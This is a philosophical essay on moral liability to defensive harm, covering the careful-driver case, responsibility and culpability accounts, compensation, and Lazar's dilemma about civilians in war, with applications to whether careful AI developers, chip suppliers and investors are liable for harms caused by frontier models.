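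If Otsuka is right, people who are not responsible for a threat are not liable, however directly their bodies cause it. He applies this to the careful driver's car. If the driver has been thrown out and only a small child remains inside, Otsuka thinks the pedestrian may not blow up the car, because the child is in the same position as the person trapped in the trolley. If only the driver is inside, Otsuka thinks the pedestrian may blow it up. The car is equally dangerous in both cases, but the driver chose to take it on the road.

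Otsuka uses this contrast to argue against philosophers who think that neither the driver nor the pedestrian has lost any rights and that each may put their own life first. If that were the whole explanation, the pedestrian would be as justified in killing the child as in killing the driver.

### What Otsuka held from 1994 to 2016

Otsuka thoroughly defends the falling man, but he has also argued since 1994 that blameless people can be liable. That year he argued both that it is wrong to kill nonresponsible threats and that it is permissible to kill the dignitary. He repeats both claims in the 2013 draft, where he also endorses McMahan's verdict on the careful driver.

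In the draft, Otsuka also answers Quong, who thinks the dignitary is liable but the driver is not, because only the dignitary treats someone as if he had no right against being killed. Otsuka calls this a deep and important difference, but thinks the driver is still liable, though to less harm because of it.

In the abstract of the published chapter, *The moral responsibility account of liability to defensive killing* (Otsuka, 2016), he again defends the permissibility of killing a threat who is blameless but morally responsible. He narrows his other claim, saying only that it is impermissible to kill a *passive* nonresponsible threat. This covers the falling man but not someone who attacks under the influence of a drug. The change does not help the driver, who is responsible for the threat she poses.

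The test for responsibility in Otsuka's chapter, as quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is that a person must be of sound mind, in control of her actions and aware that what she is doing is dangerous. McMahan's test also covers people who were unaware of a danger but ought to have foreseen it. Read literally, Otsuka's test is more lenient towards someone who never looked into the dangers of what she was doing. But Burri takes him to mean that the danger must have been foreseeable, and Dworkin's definition of option luck also includes risks that a person should have anticipated.

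### How much the gamble argument proves

Otsuka's writings contain the beginnings of a strong case against the driver's liability. He insists that the path of the falling man's body cannot remove his protection against being killed. Yet if two drivers are equally careful and one's car veers towards a pedestrian, only that driver is supposed to be liable, even though the two differ only in what their cars did. If movements a person cannot control do not affect the falling man's rights, it is unclear why they should make one of the drivers liable to be killed.

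Otsuka can reply that the falling man never gambled, whereas the two drivers did. It is not unfair if two people place the same bet and only the loser bears the loss. Hartman, in *Moral Luck and the Unfairness of Morality*, argues that it is unstable to accept some kinds of moral luck and reject others on the ground that they would make morality unfair. But in his 2009 article, Otsuka also gives a reason other than unfairness for rejecting brute moral luck.

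Burri challenges the comparison with betting further. She imagines a society in which everyone has the same abilities, preferences and options, and everyone drives about equally often, although public transport would be nearly as good. The pedestrian in danger tonight was driving yesterday. He can hardly say that the driver should die because she gambled, when he regularly takes the same gamble. Burri compares the driver and the pedestrian to two investors who research equally carefully and buy shares, but one makes a profit and the other a loss. Letting the second investor bear the loss may be efficient, but the investors' choices give us no reason to think it more just.

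The gamble must also have been reasonably avoidable. Burri supposes that the driver has a disability that makes walking painful, and that she dislikes driving but would be much worse off without it. The pedestrian loves walking and does not need a car. It does not seem just to make the driver bear the harm from a gamble she would gladly have given up for a safe alternative.

Burri's most damaging point is that responsibility for a choice does not by itself determine the stakes of that choice. A society could make drivers bear all the costs of driving, or it could let the costs of careful driving fall on whoever happens to suffer them. If everybody has equally good options and knows the rules in advance, she argues, either arrangement is compatible with holding people responsible for their choices, so we would need a further moral reason to put the cost on drivers. She concludes that the appeal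 to responsibility supports liability only in a society where people have equal opportunities, can avoid the gambles, and do not all impose the same risks on one another, where the rules are publicly known, and where there is an independent reason to make risk-takers pay. These conditions do not generally hold in the actual world.

Otsuka's argument has a gap. A roulette player knows what she has staked because the casino has rules. To say that the driver staked her immunity from being killed, we must already accept a moral rule that people lose this immunity when they accidentally endanger others, and that rule is in dispute. In 1994, Otsuka claimed only that it is not unfair for a risk-taker to lose her immunity. That claim answers a complaint she might make, but it does not establish that she has lost her immunity.

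The missing reason may be that the pedestrian has a right not to be killed. A rule that made pedestrians bear the harm from careful driving would require him to die so that someone else could drive to the cinema. Burri responds that such a rule would not permit drivers to inflict harm on anyone, only to drive with due care, knowing that harm will sometimes result. But the pedestrian did not acquire his right from the rules of the road, and it is doubtful that he loses it by being told that walking is risky. If the argument depends on his right, however, it is no longer mainly about distributing the results of gambles. *Defensive Liability* (Burri 2021) argues that defensive liability is about enforcing rights and not about distributive justice at all.

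Some of Burri's conditions are easier to meet for frontier AI than for driving. Most people a powerful model might harm do not train models, so they impose no similar risk on its developer, although many may use its products. A company also usually has more freedom to turn down a risky project than a disabled person has to give up her car. The developer's best complaint would be that nobody had told it what it stood to lose, and a law that set the charge in advance would largely resolve this.

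Even if the driver is liable, the extent of her liability is unclear, because Otsuka does not say how far Quong's point reduces it. If the reduction is large enough, she might be liable to serious injury but not to death, and the pedestrian would need another justification for killing her. Otsuka does not seem to think the reduction is that large, though he is cautious, saying that liability to defensive killing "might well be" a consequence of blameless but responsible agency. A careful AI developer would be entitled to the same reduction as the driver, because training a model does not involve treating anyone as having no right against harm.

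## Objections that the driver has done too little to be liable

Critics of McMahan's verdict generally accept that the careful driver chose to drive and knew that driving can kill, but they deny that this makes her liable to be killed. Some think she is liable to nothing, and others think she is liable only to something well short of death. The difference matters for applying the account to companies, because a good reason not to kill the driver may not be a reason to excuse her from paying compensation.

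### A slight difference and a grave harm

In *Responsibility, Risk, and Killing in Self-Defense* (2009), Lazar argues that the difference between the driver and the pedestrian is too slight to justify so great a difference in what each may have to suffer. He reasons that the right not to be killed is so important that a person loses it only if something substantial sets her apart from the person she endangers. The only difference here, he argues, is that the driver took a tiny and reasonable risk, which is not substantial enough, so she keeps her right just as the pedestrian keeps his. Otsuka cites Lazar's article as an extensive defence of this symmetry between them.

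McMahan's supporters may answer that the driver's responsibility sets her apart, and not merely the risk she took. Lazar thinks this argument collapses into the argument from risk, and it may. The man whose phone sets off a bomb acts as freely as the driver does, but McMahan calls only the driver responsible, because only she took a foreseeable risk. If that risk is too small to make her liable to be killed, adding that she is responsible for having taken it doesn't help.

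The pedestrian may also have taken a risk by walking beside a road. To avoid this complication, Bazargan moves the case to a poor village where cars rarely appear. The driver's chance of hitting some villager is small, but much greater than any particular villager's chance of being hit. We can suppose that her risk is just large enough to make her responsible for an accident, while each villager's is too small to make them responsible. This ensures that the two parties differ in responsibility, but it does not make the difference any larger, so it does not answer Lazar's main complaint.

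McMahan rejects the first step of the argument. He thinks liability is comparative, so even slight responsibility can settle which of two people should bear a harm that they cannot share. He adds that the comparison does not favour victims as such. If the pedestrian were slightly responsible for the danger and the driver were not responsible at all, the pedestrian should bear the harm. Even where the driver is responsible, some other important difference between them could outweigh her responsibility.

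Small differences in responsibility can decide large matters. Suppose two patients will die without a drug, and the hospital has only one dose left because one of them, through no carelessness, knocked the other vial off a table. It doesn't seem outrageous to give the remaining dose to the patient who didn't break the vial. But a doctor who does this lets the other patient die, whereas a passer-by who blows up the car kills the driver. Most people think that killing someone needs a stronger justification than choosing whom to save.

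*Killing Minimally Responsible Threats* (Bazargan 2014) describes an adult who wants an ice cream and crosses a street she knows to be dangerous for pedestrians. A careful driver loses control and heads towards her. The driver is slightly more responsible than she is for the fact that one of them will die, but Bazargan thinks that this slight difference cannot override the restriction on intentional killing, and that a third party must not intervene. McMahan could reply that the restriction does not protect people who are liable, but the comparison was supposed to establish that the driver is liable, so he cannot assume it. The comparative reply is therefore more convincing as an account of how to allocate a loss than as a justification for killing.

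### Treating people as if they had no rights

Quong agrees with McMahan that blameless people can be liable, but he does not think taking a foreseeable risk is enough. In *Liability to Defensive Harm* (2012), he looks at how a person treats those she endangers. The dignitary who sees a hologram of a pistol draws her own on a man because she mistakenly believes he has lost his right not to be shot. In a passage that Otsuka quotes, Quong calls it "a grave matter" to treat people as if they lacked rights against harm. He thinks it fair that someone who does this may become liable if she turns out to be mistaken.

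The driver makes no such judgement about anyone. The case for allowing people to drive rests on weighing the benefits against the harms, including accidental deaths, and does not require assuming that those who die had no right to be spared. The driver also assumes nothing about the pedestrian's rights as her car slides towards him. Quong therefore concludes that the driver has not lost any of her rights.

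He thinks the pedestrian and the driver may still each defend their own life, even though doing so infringes the other's right. Philosophers call such a permission agent-relative because it depends on whose life is at stake, and a passing stranger would not have it.

Quong's view fits the widespread belief that it is worse to harm people intentionally than by accident. But it treats the dignitary, who had only seconds to choose, more harshly than the driver, who had plenty of time. If it matters what people could reasonably have avoided, the driver seems to have the weaker complaint. Kimberly Ferzan, a legal philosopher who thinks that liability requires culpability, makes a related point about the resident who mistakes a harmless visitor for a killer. The resident is gambling whatever she does, because holding back risks her own life. Bazargan replies that gambling with someone else's life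 is morally different from gambling with one's own, and he agrees with Quong that intentional killing makes a difference. He holds the resident more responsible than the driver because shooting someone is a much greater moral risk than driving, but he thinks both are liable to some harm.

Otsuka replies to Quong by contrasting a car that contains only the driver with one that contains only a child. The pedestrian seems to have less justification for killing the child. Our special concern for children might be influencing this judgment, so we can replace the child with an adult whom somebody has drugged and left on the back seat. Many people will still think the pedestrian has more reason to spare the passenger than the driver.

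This is a good reason to think that the driver's choice matters, but it does not show that she is liable to be killed. Her choice might reduce her protection without removing it, so that the pedestrian would need less justification for killing her than for killing the passenger, but would still need some. Otsuka's example counts against the claim that the driver is liable to no harm at all, but it does not rule out this intermediate position, which Bazargan holds.

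### A real line, but no reason to put it there

Burri defends the responsibility account against one objection, then presses another. McMahan needs a principled distinction between the driver and the homeowner whose light switch will kill his neighbour. The obvious suggestion is that the driver imposes a larger risk. An activity might count as foreseeably risky if an hour of it has more than a one-in-a-million chance of seriously harming someone.

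Burri rejects this suggestion with the example of an experienced dog owner who takes a gentle dog for a walk. The risk depends on the breed, the route, the leash and much else, so the owner can hardly work out whether it is above or below the threshold. There may not even be a correct answer. If the probability of an accident is the frequency of accidents among similar walks, it depends on which walks we count as similar. Experienced owners of gentle dogs may have had one accident rate in 2018 and a different one over the ten years to 2018, and nothing makes either figure the true risk of this walk.

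Burri proposes looking at duties of care instead. She defines an activity as foreseeably risk-imposing if and only if it is permissible on the evidence only for people who take certain precautions. Drivers must have proper training, slow down in bad weather and stay sober. Switching on a hall light requires no comparable precautions. A driver who knows that she has these duties can recognise that driving is dangerous and that care will reduce the danger without eliminating it. The homeowner has no such reason to think about his neighbour.

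She adds that a danger does not count if nobody could reasonably know about it. If it turned out that inhaling another person's bad breath can cause lung cancer, people who talk to their friends today would not be responsible for the resulting cancers. She also holds that a person is responsible only for the kinds of harm that her precautions are meant to prevent. If a car passes at a moderate speed and its engine noise startles a man recovering from heart trouble on his porch into a heart attack, the driver is not responsible, because none of the driver's duties of care is meant to prevent that kind of harm.

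Burri thinks that the driver and the homeowner are different, but she denies that anyone has explained why the difference should decide which of them dies. She challenges the argument that it is fair to make people bear the results of their own gambles. She finds this argument in Otsuka and McMahan, and also in Kerah Gordon-Solmon's *What Makes a Person Liable to Defensive Harm?* (2018), which appeals to "distributive fairness". In reply, Burri quotes the political philosopher Serena Olsaretti, who says that even if we hold people responsible for their choices, it remains "an open question what consequences those choices should have".

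An independent reason might settle the question. Economists argue that people who bear the full costs of their self-interested activities will engage in them to the extent that is best for society, which favours placing the costs on drivers. But Burri, citing Lazar's 2009 article, points out that welfare might suffer if people armed themselves against one another's risky activities. We would have to estimate and balance these effects, and the result might differ between activities or societies.

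Burri sees this as a further problem, because she shares what she takes to be a common intuition that the grounds of liability to defensive harm do not depend much on how society is arranged. The driver's liability does not fit this intuition if it depends on equal opportunities, public rules and the effects on general welfare. Culpability fits it better, because a culpable person could by definition have avoided what she did, and ought to have known that she should have, however unjust her society is. Burri therefore suggests that culpability is the basis of liability to defensive harm after all.

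On the culpability account, the careful driver is not liable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that many people find it implausibly restrictive to forbid killing in self-defence in such cases. But the culpability account forbids it only if it is always wrong to kill someone who is not liable to be killed. Quong avoids this conclusion by arguing that the pedestrian may put his own life first. Bazargan avoids it in another way, which would also allow a stranger to help the pedestrian.

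### Partly liable, and killed as the lesser evil

Bazargan thinks the driver's slight responsibility makes her liable to a slight harm. To find the limit, we multiply the harm she threatens by her degree of responsibility. If she is 5% responsible for a threatened death, she is liable to no more harm than someone fully culpable for threatening a harm 5% as bad as death. Bazargan's example of such a harm is a broken wrist. Since we may not kill a man to stop him from breaking someone's wrist, the driver is not liable to be killed.

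Anyone who kills her must justify the rest of the harm as the lesser evil. This is harder than it sounds, and Bazargan illustrates the difficulty with figures:

- Suppose that being fully culpable makes a person liable to ten times as much harm. The driver is then liable to ten times 5%, or half, of the harm her victim would suffer.
- If the victim is twenty years old and would lose sixty years of life, the half to which she is not liable is equivalent to thirty years.
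- Suppose that we may harm people who are not liable only to prevent at least ten times as much harm. Killing the driver would then have to save 300 years of life.

The pedestrian has only sixty years to lose. Bazargan therefore argues that we should discount the excess harm to the driver, because she bears some responsibility for the fact that someone must die and the pedestrian bears none. He does not say how large the discount should be, but on his own figures the driver's thirty years would have to count for no more than six. That is a large discount for someone who is only 5% responsible, and it seems to revive Lazar's worry that a small difference in responsibility is being given too much weight.

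The figures are only illustrative, but 5% of the harm of death doesn't match the example of a broken wrist. If death deprives someone of sixty years of life, 5% of that harm is the loss of three years, which is far worse than a broken wrist. Whether the driver is liable to a minor injury or a devastating one therefore depends on how we measure harm.

Someone might object that Bazargan counts the driver's responsibility twice, once to determine what she is liable to and again to discount any harm beyond that. He replies that whoever dies can complain of suffering more harm than they are liable to, but the pedestrian could also complain that a more responsible person escaped. Murray (2014), in *Beyond Moral Responsibility and Lesser-Evils*, still doubts that the lesser-evil justification is strong enough. He suggests that when no other moral difference decides the matter, what people deserve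 for their earlier conduct may sometimes do so. Most pedestrians could not rely on this, because they know nothing about the driver's past.

The mixed account has advantages over McMahan's. Suppose several careful drivers independently lose control, and each will kill the same pedestrian unless he kills that driver. Bazargan says that virtually everyone thinks it wrong for the pedestrian to kill them all. McMahan explains this by saying that each death leaves some unfairness, which adds up. Bazargan objects that McMahan is not entitled to this explanation, because if each driver is liable to be killed, killing her does not wrong her, and she can complain only "against the gods, but not against us". On the mixed account, each killing infringes a right, and after enough of these infringements, killing is no longer the lesser evil.

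The account also explains why the driver's estate could have a claim to compensation. McMahan accepts that she might be owed something, but he thinks this may require giving up the principle that nobody can claim compensation for a harm to which she was liable. Giving up that principle may be less of a problem than Bazargan supposes. If four friends eat together and the restaurant will accept only one of their cards, they do not wrong the cardholder by asking her to pay the whole bill, but they owe her their shares afterwards. Bazargan could reply that she was liable only to lend them the money. The choice between these descriptions hardly matters for a restaurant bill, but it matters much more when the burden is death, because nobody can pay the driver back.

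Bazargan's view also implies that the driver may be permitted to fight back, since the pedestrian would be infringing a right the driver still has. Some readers will find this unwelcome.

Unlike McMahan, Bazargan makes an exception for a careful ambulance driver who loses control on the way to an emergency. He argues that we are all better off with ambulances and have hypothetically accepted their risks, so the person in danger shares some responsibility. The remaining difference in responsibility between the two is, in his view, too small to justify killing the driver. He does not extend this to ordinary driving, because public transport could provide the same benefits with less risk. A company relying on this argument would have to consider whether people could get the benefits of its products more safely, not just whether the products are useful.

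But slight responsibility does not always keep liability low. In another of Bazargan's cases, a driver transports volatile materials with every reasonable precaution, but an explosion threatens twenty people. If she is 5% responsible, her share of the twenty deaths is equivalent to one death, so she is liable to be killed even on the mixed account. This assumes that we can add up harms to different people. If we can, slight responsibility gives the least protection against liability to those whose activities could cause the greatest disasters.

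### Liability to pay

Quong's objection gives the driver no defence against a claim for money. Quong is explaining when people lose their rights against defensive force, and a person can owe money without having treated others as if they had no rights. Feinberg's backpacker, for example, can acknowledge that the cabin and its furniture belong to someone else and still plausibly owe the owner for what he burned.

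Lazar's objection is mainly about the size of the harm, and a payment can be as small as we like. If he is right, a careful driver should not have to ruin herself to pay for an accident, but she may still owe a contribution. The objection would rule out even a contribution if it meant that taking a small, reasonable risk makes no moral difference between the driver and the person she endangers. McMahan compares his view to claims in the theory of corrective justice that minimal fault can make someone liable to pay substantial compensation. The comparison is helpful, but it does not fully cover the driver, because she was not at fault at all.

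Bazargan's account makes the driver liable for part of the harm. Applied to money, his formula would make someone who was 5% responsible for a $100 million loss liable for $5 million. Making her pay more would require another justification.

Ferzan and the philosopher David Rodin object to holding the driver liable. Ferzan says that the driver behaves "in a cautious and admirable way", and Rodin points out that she has met all her obligations to minimise the risk. If meeting one's obligations, given the available evidence, protects a person from every kind of liability, the driver cannot owe compensation either.

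Bazargan answers with a variant of the cabin case, in which an injured walker breaks in to bandage his wounds. The walker is justified but still owes the owner for the window and the supplies, so acting permissibly does not protect people from every cost. This is a good reply to the general principle, unless one agrees with Christie that people who destroy property to save a life owe nothing. But the walker deliberately takes someone else's property, whereas the driver uses nothing of the pedestrian's, so his duty to pay for the bandages does not show that she must pay for an accident.

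In a closer comparison from Bazargan, someone takes every precaution when setting off legal fireworks in his garden, but a stray rocket hits a passer-by in the eye. Many people will think he should compensate the passer-by. Bazargan observes that Anglo-American law would not make the careful driver compensate the pedestrian, but he attributes this to the perceived social usefulness of driving rather than the driver's lack of fault. He recognises that he is defending a moral counterpart of strict liability, the legal duty to pay for harm even if one took all due care. He does not claim to have defended it completely.

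Bazargan reads Ferzan as requiring culpability for liability to defensive harm but not for liability to pay compensation. On that view, we could make the driver pay compensation but could not kill her. Bazargan thinks this division is arbitrary, because having to pay compensation can also damage a person's health. In his example, someone negligently injures himself and a stranger, and paying for the stranger's surgery leaves him unable to afford his own. But Bazargan counts negligent people as culpable in his 2014 article, so the example does not show that a blameless person could be liable to serious bodily harm, and Ferzan can keep her division.

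Burri's objection extends more directly to payment. If we cannot decide which of two people should die from the fact that the driver gambled, we cannot decide from it which of them should pay for a broken leg. But another justification is easier to find when only money is at stake. The economists' argument supports charging people for the damage they cause, and charging them does not require anyone to carry explosives. It is also unsurprising if what people owe after an accident varies with the rules of their society. Burri accepts that independent reasons of this kind might justify making risk-takers bear the costs even in an unjust society. In that case, the reasons for the rule would justify the charge, and the driver's responsibility for her choice would not be enough by itself.

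## Lazar's dilemma about how much responsibility is enough

If careful driving can make someone liable when it goes wrong, many smaller contributions to a harm may make people liable too. Lazar turned this worry into a dilemma in his 2010 review of McMahan's *Killing in War*. He was writing about soldiers and civilians, but the problem arises for any undertaking to which many people contribute.

### Total war or pacifism

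Most people think that soldiers may kill enemy soldiers but must not target civilians. The political theorist Michael Walzer defends this view by arguing that people lose their protection against attack when they threaten others, whether or not their cause is just. McMahan disagrees, arguing that soldiers who defend their country against an unjust invasion have done nothing to lose their right to life, so only the invaders are liable to attack.

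Lazar accepts this criticism of Walzer, but he asks how responsible a person must be for an unjust war before she is liable to be killed. If the threshold is low, any voluntary act that foreseeably helps the war is enough. People in a modern democracy pay for their government's wars and vote for the politicians who start them, so nearly all adults on the unjust side would be liable, and the theory would risk permitting total war.

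If the threshold of responsibility for liability is high, most civilians are not liable to be killed, but neither are many of the invading soldiers, and the defenders cannot tell which ones. Pilots and gunners aim at coordinates, and infantry often have barely enough time to see whether someone is hostile. The defenders could not fight without killing many people who are not liable. A just war would then be possible in theory but not in practice, which is a form of pacifism.

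McMahan had already conceded that his stricter 1994 view, which exempted people who innocently pose a threat, might lead to pacifism by making just wars impossible to fight. According to Lazar, this is why McMahan came to accept minimal responsibility as sufficient for liability. The low threshold that makes the careful driver liable therefore also lets a just army fight soldiers who may be blameless. But McMahan also wants to protect civilians. In *Killing in War* he holds that almost all soldiers on the unjust side are liable and that very few civilians, if any, are. Lazar argues that no threshold will produce this result.

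### How soldiers and civilians overlap

Many soldiers do little to advance a war. Lazar cites Brigadier-General S.L.A. Marshall, who claimed that only 15 to 25 percent of the Allied soldiers who could have fired their weapons in the Second World War did so. Critics dispute Marshall's methods, though other writers support his basic finding. Armies also need cooks, medics and mechanics. A Nimitz-class aircraft carrier has a crew of over 5,500 but only sixty to eighty aircraft, so very few of the crew can be directly responsible for an attack.

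Many soldiers also have good excuses. A nineteen-year-old recruit has to apply moral principles that experts dispute to facts that his government may be hiding, sometimes for legitimate reasons. During both Gulf Wars, Iraqi conscripts faced the death penalty for desertion. If nearly everyone in a society believes that soldiers may let their leaders judge whether a war is just, it is hard to call a soldier negligent for not investigating the question himself. Lazar adds that a soldier who is unsure about his cause may be protecting his family. This would not justify killing innocent people, but Lazar thinks the soldier then needs less confidence to be excused.

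Civilians also contribute to a war by paying taxes, making supplies and lending it legitimacy. A maths teacher may have taught a gunner the skills he now uses. Most of these contributions are small and unnecessary, but so are those of a soldier who never fires. Both groups probably include people who are barely involved and people who are fully culpable. Lazar's Overlap Hypothesis, as Frowe (2018) explains in *Symposium on Seth Lazar's Sparing Civilians*, is that wherever we put the threshold, a significant proportion of civilians will be as responsible for the war as a significant proportion of soldiers.

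Lazar accuses McMahan of hiding the overlap by applying a double standard. *Killing in War* says that a person must generally bear a high degree of responsibility to be liable to be killed, which protects civilians. Yet it treats soldiers as liable for small contributions that they had good reason to think were justified. For example, it holds that soldiers whose government is secretly planning an attack are liable to a pre-emptive strike, even though they don't know about the plan and haven't yet done anything.

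### McMahan's replies

In his 2011 paper, McMahan argues that a typical soldier on the unjust side meets the conditions of liability much more fully than a typical civilian, though he does not claim that every such soldier is liable. He first compares the risks they impose. Even a soldier who never fires was prepared to kill, and the support crew of an aircraft carrier make immediate and necessary contributions to its flights. A civilian's vote, by contrast, almost never changes an election, and people often vote when no war is in prospect. Taxes are compulsory and mostly pay for things other than war. If helping a country's economy were enough to make someone liable, its foreign trading partners would be liable too.

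McMahan compares the civilians to ordinary drivers in his area, and the soldiers to a driver who intends to run McMahan over if he finds him. This comparison is awkward for McMahan, because he thinks an ordinary driver becomes liable once her car is heading for someone, and the civilians' country is already killing people. A better explanation of the difference between the driver and the civilians is that the driver's risk is small only in probability. If the accident happens, her choice accounts for a large part of it, whereas each civilian taxpayer's contribution to the war remains tiny even after it has killed thousands.

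With this addition, the reply protects most voters and taxpayers without requiring liable people to be at fault. An engineer who designs a weapon may contribute more to a war than a cook in a barracks, so the reply does not cleanly divide soldiers from civilians. But McMahan claims only that most civilians are not liable.

His next reply is that killing someone who contributes so little would hardly reduce the threat, and nobody is liable to a harm that does no good. Lazar had tried to show that killing civilians could do a great deal of good. Suppose that a country can defeat an aggressor in a conventional war but would lose 20,000 of its own people. Alternatively, it can destroy the aggressor's economic and political institutions, killing 72,000 adults and 18,000 children and losing none of its own people. If the adults are liable, their deaths do not count against the attack, so the defenders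 need only compare 18,000 deaths with 20,000 and ought to choose the massacre. The example assumes that the adults are liable, contrary to the previous reply, but it does show that requiring the killing to do some good would not be enough to protect them. Lazar also cites the political scientist Robert Pape, who found that seven of thirteen completed suicide-bombing campaigns led to significant concessions.

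McMahan answers that attacks on civilians generally work by frightening the survivors into surrender. Killing a civilian to intimidate her government takes advantage of her death, whereas killing someone who is about to shoot only removes a danger. Philosophers call the first kind of harm opportunistic, and McMahan thinks the conditions for liability to it are stricter and may include significant culpability. But he accepts that a minimally responsible civilian could be liable to be killed if killing her would prevent her from making a small but necessary contribution to someone's death.

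This is a strong reply to the charge that his account permits terrorism, but it is less helpful with people who have authority over a war. Frowe reports an objection by Cheyney Ryan, who imagines Mafia bosses ordering a violent turf war. Harming the bosses to make them stop does not seem to use them wrongfully. Ryan thinks the same may be true of citizens who authorise a war. This is doubtful for an individual voter, who cannot call the war off, but more plausible for a minister.

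### A thousand people at the door

Killing every civilian who contributes to a war might still end it without intimidating anyone, by cutting off the army's money and supplies. McMahan replies with his case of a thousand attackers queuing outside your door. Killing them all seems disproportionate if they are only minimally responsible, though any one of them would have been liable if he had come alone.

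It is puzzling that the number of other people in the queue should affect what may be done to each. Larger numbers can mean that each person contributes less to a war effort, but everyone at the door poses a complete threat to your life. McMahan considers the idea that harm to liable people is still bad, so that enough of it becomes excessive, but he objects that this would also protect a long enough queue of murderers. He therefore relies on the unfairness of a burden that could not be shared. He calls this a moral "remainder", and thinks that killing a murderer leaves none.

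McMahan had earlier appealed to numbers in a case where minimally responsible guards are holding an innocent prisoner. He thought it might be wrong to kill the guards if there were enough of them. Lazar rejected this because each guard is more responsible for the situation than the prisoner, and hiring more guards does not change that. If it did, a gang could protect its members by recruiting. The idea of a remainder helps McMahan here, since it gives him a reason to care about numbers that does not depend on comparing one guard with one prisoner. As for the gang, people who joined it to exploit the rule would hardly be blameless.

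But the same idea applies to soldiers. If an invading army consists largely of conscripts with good excuses, killing thousands of them leaves thousands of remainders, and fighting a just war becomes difficult again. McMahan has to add that soldiers contribute more than civilians and that killing them is more effective. The argument about numbers limits how many minimally responsible people we may kill, but we cannot use it to determine which of them are above the threshold.

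### What a defender needs to know

Strawser, in *Walking the Tightrope of Just War*, defends McMahan by asking how much anyone needs to know before using force. If a stranger charges at you with a knife, most people think you may defend yourself, even though you know nothing about his history or reasons and he might not be responsible for what he is doing. A Polish soldier facing the Nazi invasion also needed evidence that his cause was just, and an unprovoked attack could provide it. Strawser concludes that soldiers usually face more uncertainty than people defending themselves at home, but that it is the same kind of uncertainty.

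McMahan adds that defenders may know roughly what proportion of the enemy is liable. If they reasonably believe it is 95%, it may be permissible on the evidence to shoot an enemy soldier about whom they know nothing else. He compares the remaining 5% to a civilian whom the enemy has forced into uniform and hidden among 99 soldiers. In his view, a helicopter crew that shoots all 100 does not violate the rule against intentionally killing the innocent. Lazar had objected to an earlier version of this idea, arguing that a soldier who aims at a man's head and fires intends to kill that man, whether or not the man turns out to be liable.

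These replies show that a just army does not need certainty, but not that nearly all enemy soldiers are liable. McMahan only supposes the 95% figure, and the true proportion depends on the threshold. With a high threshold, it might be 40%, which would make firing at a stranger in uniform much harder to defend.

Strawser's argument is more successful for civilians. He says that their contributions to a war are usually negligible, and foreseeably so, because they have little reason to believe their actions will make a difference. The likely exceptions are high-level decision-makers. Even then, the defenders would need to know that killing them was necessary and that capturing them, for example, would not be enough.

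He also suggests a revision under which no one could be liable for an act that was permissible on the evidence. This would make liability easier to judge, but neither the careful driver nor an AI developer whose decisions were reasonable at the time would be liable. The revision avoids Lazar's dilemma by giving up the careful driver's liability, the verdict that makes McMahan's account distinctive. Most of Strawser's defence does not depend on the revision.

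### Whether contributions can be ranked

McMahan's case for protecting civilians depends on telling large contributions from small ones. Beebee and Kaiserman (2020), in *Causal Contribution in War*, offer a way to measure them. When several causes produce an effect together, each cause's contribution is the probability of the effect given that cause and the background conditions, divided by the sum of the corresponding probabilities for all the causes. Suppose a drunk driver crashes in a rainstorm. If the probability of the crash was 0.9 given his drunkenness and 0.2 given the rain, his drunkenness contributed 0.9/(0.9 + 0.2), or about 0.82, and the rain contributed about 0.18.

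On this measure, somebody who tightens a screw on a tank contributes very little if anyone could have done it and inspectors will check the screw again. She may contribute a great deal if the job needed a rare specialist who noticed the loose screw by chance. Beebee and Kaiserman conclude that a threshold could leave many people on each side, which would avoid the choice between total war and pacifism. But the threshold would probably not separate soldiers from civilians, or even drivers of munitions trucks from factory workers.

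Other philosophers doubt that the size of a contribution matters. In *Causation, Culpability and Liability*, Tadros describes two women who each write to a hit man asking him to kill the same victim. One letter gets lost. Tadros thinks that if the victim can save himself by forcing either woman to protect him, he should choose the one whose letter arrived, so causing a threat matters. But according to Beebee and Kaiserman, he denies that causing more of a threat makes a person liable to more harm. Frowe likewise holds that it matters whether someone contributes, not how much. Sartorio, in *Causation Doesn’t Come in Degrees*, goes further and questions whether causation has degrees at all.

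If they are right, McMahan's best argument for protecting taxpayers fails. Frowe accepts this consequence. As Beebee and Kaiserman describe her view, many civilians on the unjust side have lost their right not to be killed, and are safe only because attackers cannot identify them or cannot reach them without killing innocent people. That is a lot to accept in order to avoid a vague distinction. We may still be able to rank a minister who orders an invasion above a pensioner who pays tax on her savings, even if we cannot rank a truck driver and a mechanic.

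Frowe reports that Lazar now leans towards a high threshold. He thinks that most civilians and many soldiers are not liable, so the justification for a war must rely heavily on its being the lesser evil. Yitzhak Benbaji objects that this leaves Lazar with a version of his own dilemma. Killing large numbers of soldiers who are not liable may be bad enough to rule out war, and if too many soldiers would die, killing civilians might be the lesser evil.

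### The same dilemma for an AI company

Suppose a developer takes every reasonable precaution in training and releasing a model, which then seriously harms people who never agreed to the risk. The developer's chip supplier, investors and subscribers helped make this possible. They too acted voluntarily, and they may all have known that powerful models carry some risk. If acting voluntarily with that knowledge is enough to make the developer liable, it seems to be enough to make them liable as well. Requiring fault would protect them, but the careful developer would then escape liability too.

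Lazar gives an example close to the supplier's position. A gunsmith legally sells a weapon to a man who, unknown to her, intends to attack his former boss. Lazar thinks McMahan's account makes her minimally responsible for the attack, because people know buyers sometimes misuse guns. A chip supplier could reply that most of its chips never contribute to anything dangerous. This reply is weaker if the supplier has built a system specifically for training frontier models.

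McMahan's point about the size of contributions separates the developer from ordinary customers. One subscription, or a pension fund's tiny shareholding, does not determine whether a company trains a model, just as one vote does not determine whether a country goes to war. But there would be no such model without the developer's decision to train and release it. The developer's risk, like the driver's, may be very unlikely to lead to harm, but if it does, the developer's choice will account for a large part of what happened.

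This does not clear every supplier and investor. A firm that provides scarce chips for a particular training project, or an investor who pays for most of it, resembles the support crew on the aircraft carrier. An investor with enough control to stop the release is also somewhat like Ryan's Mafia boss. It seems right that these parties do not escape liability merely because someone else writes the code.

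The availability of rivals is a poor reason to excuse the developer whose model did the damage, though it may affect whether stopping one developer would make the world safer. A developer might argue that its contribution was small because a rival would have trained an equally dangerous model. Beebee and Kaiserman's measure lends this some support, since on that measure someone whom others were ready to replace usually contributes less. But a driver who skids into a pedestrian is no less liable because the equally careful driver behind her would have skidded on the same ice.

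The argument about effectiveness works well while a threat can still be averted. The developer can often restrict or withdraw its model, but taking money from subscribers would not make the model safer. A chip supplier may be able to prevent a model from being trained, but refusing to sell more chips may achieve little once the model is released. After the harm has happened, however, the argument no longer rules out liability for anyone who can pay. Killing a taxpayer would not bring back the victims of a war, whereas an investor's money can repair as much damage as the same amount from the developer.

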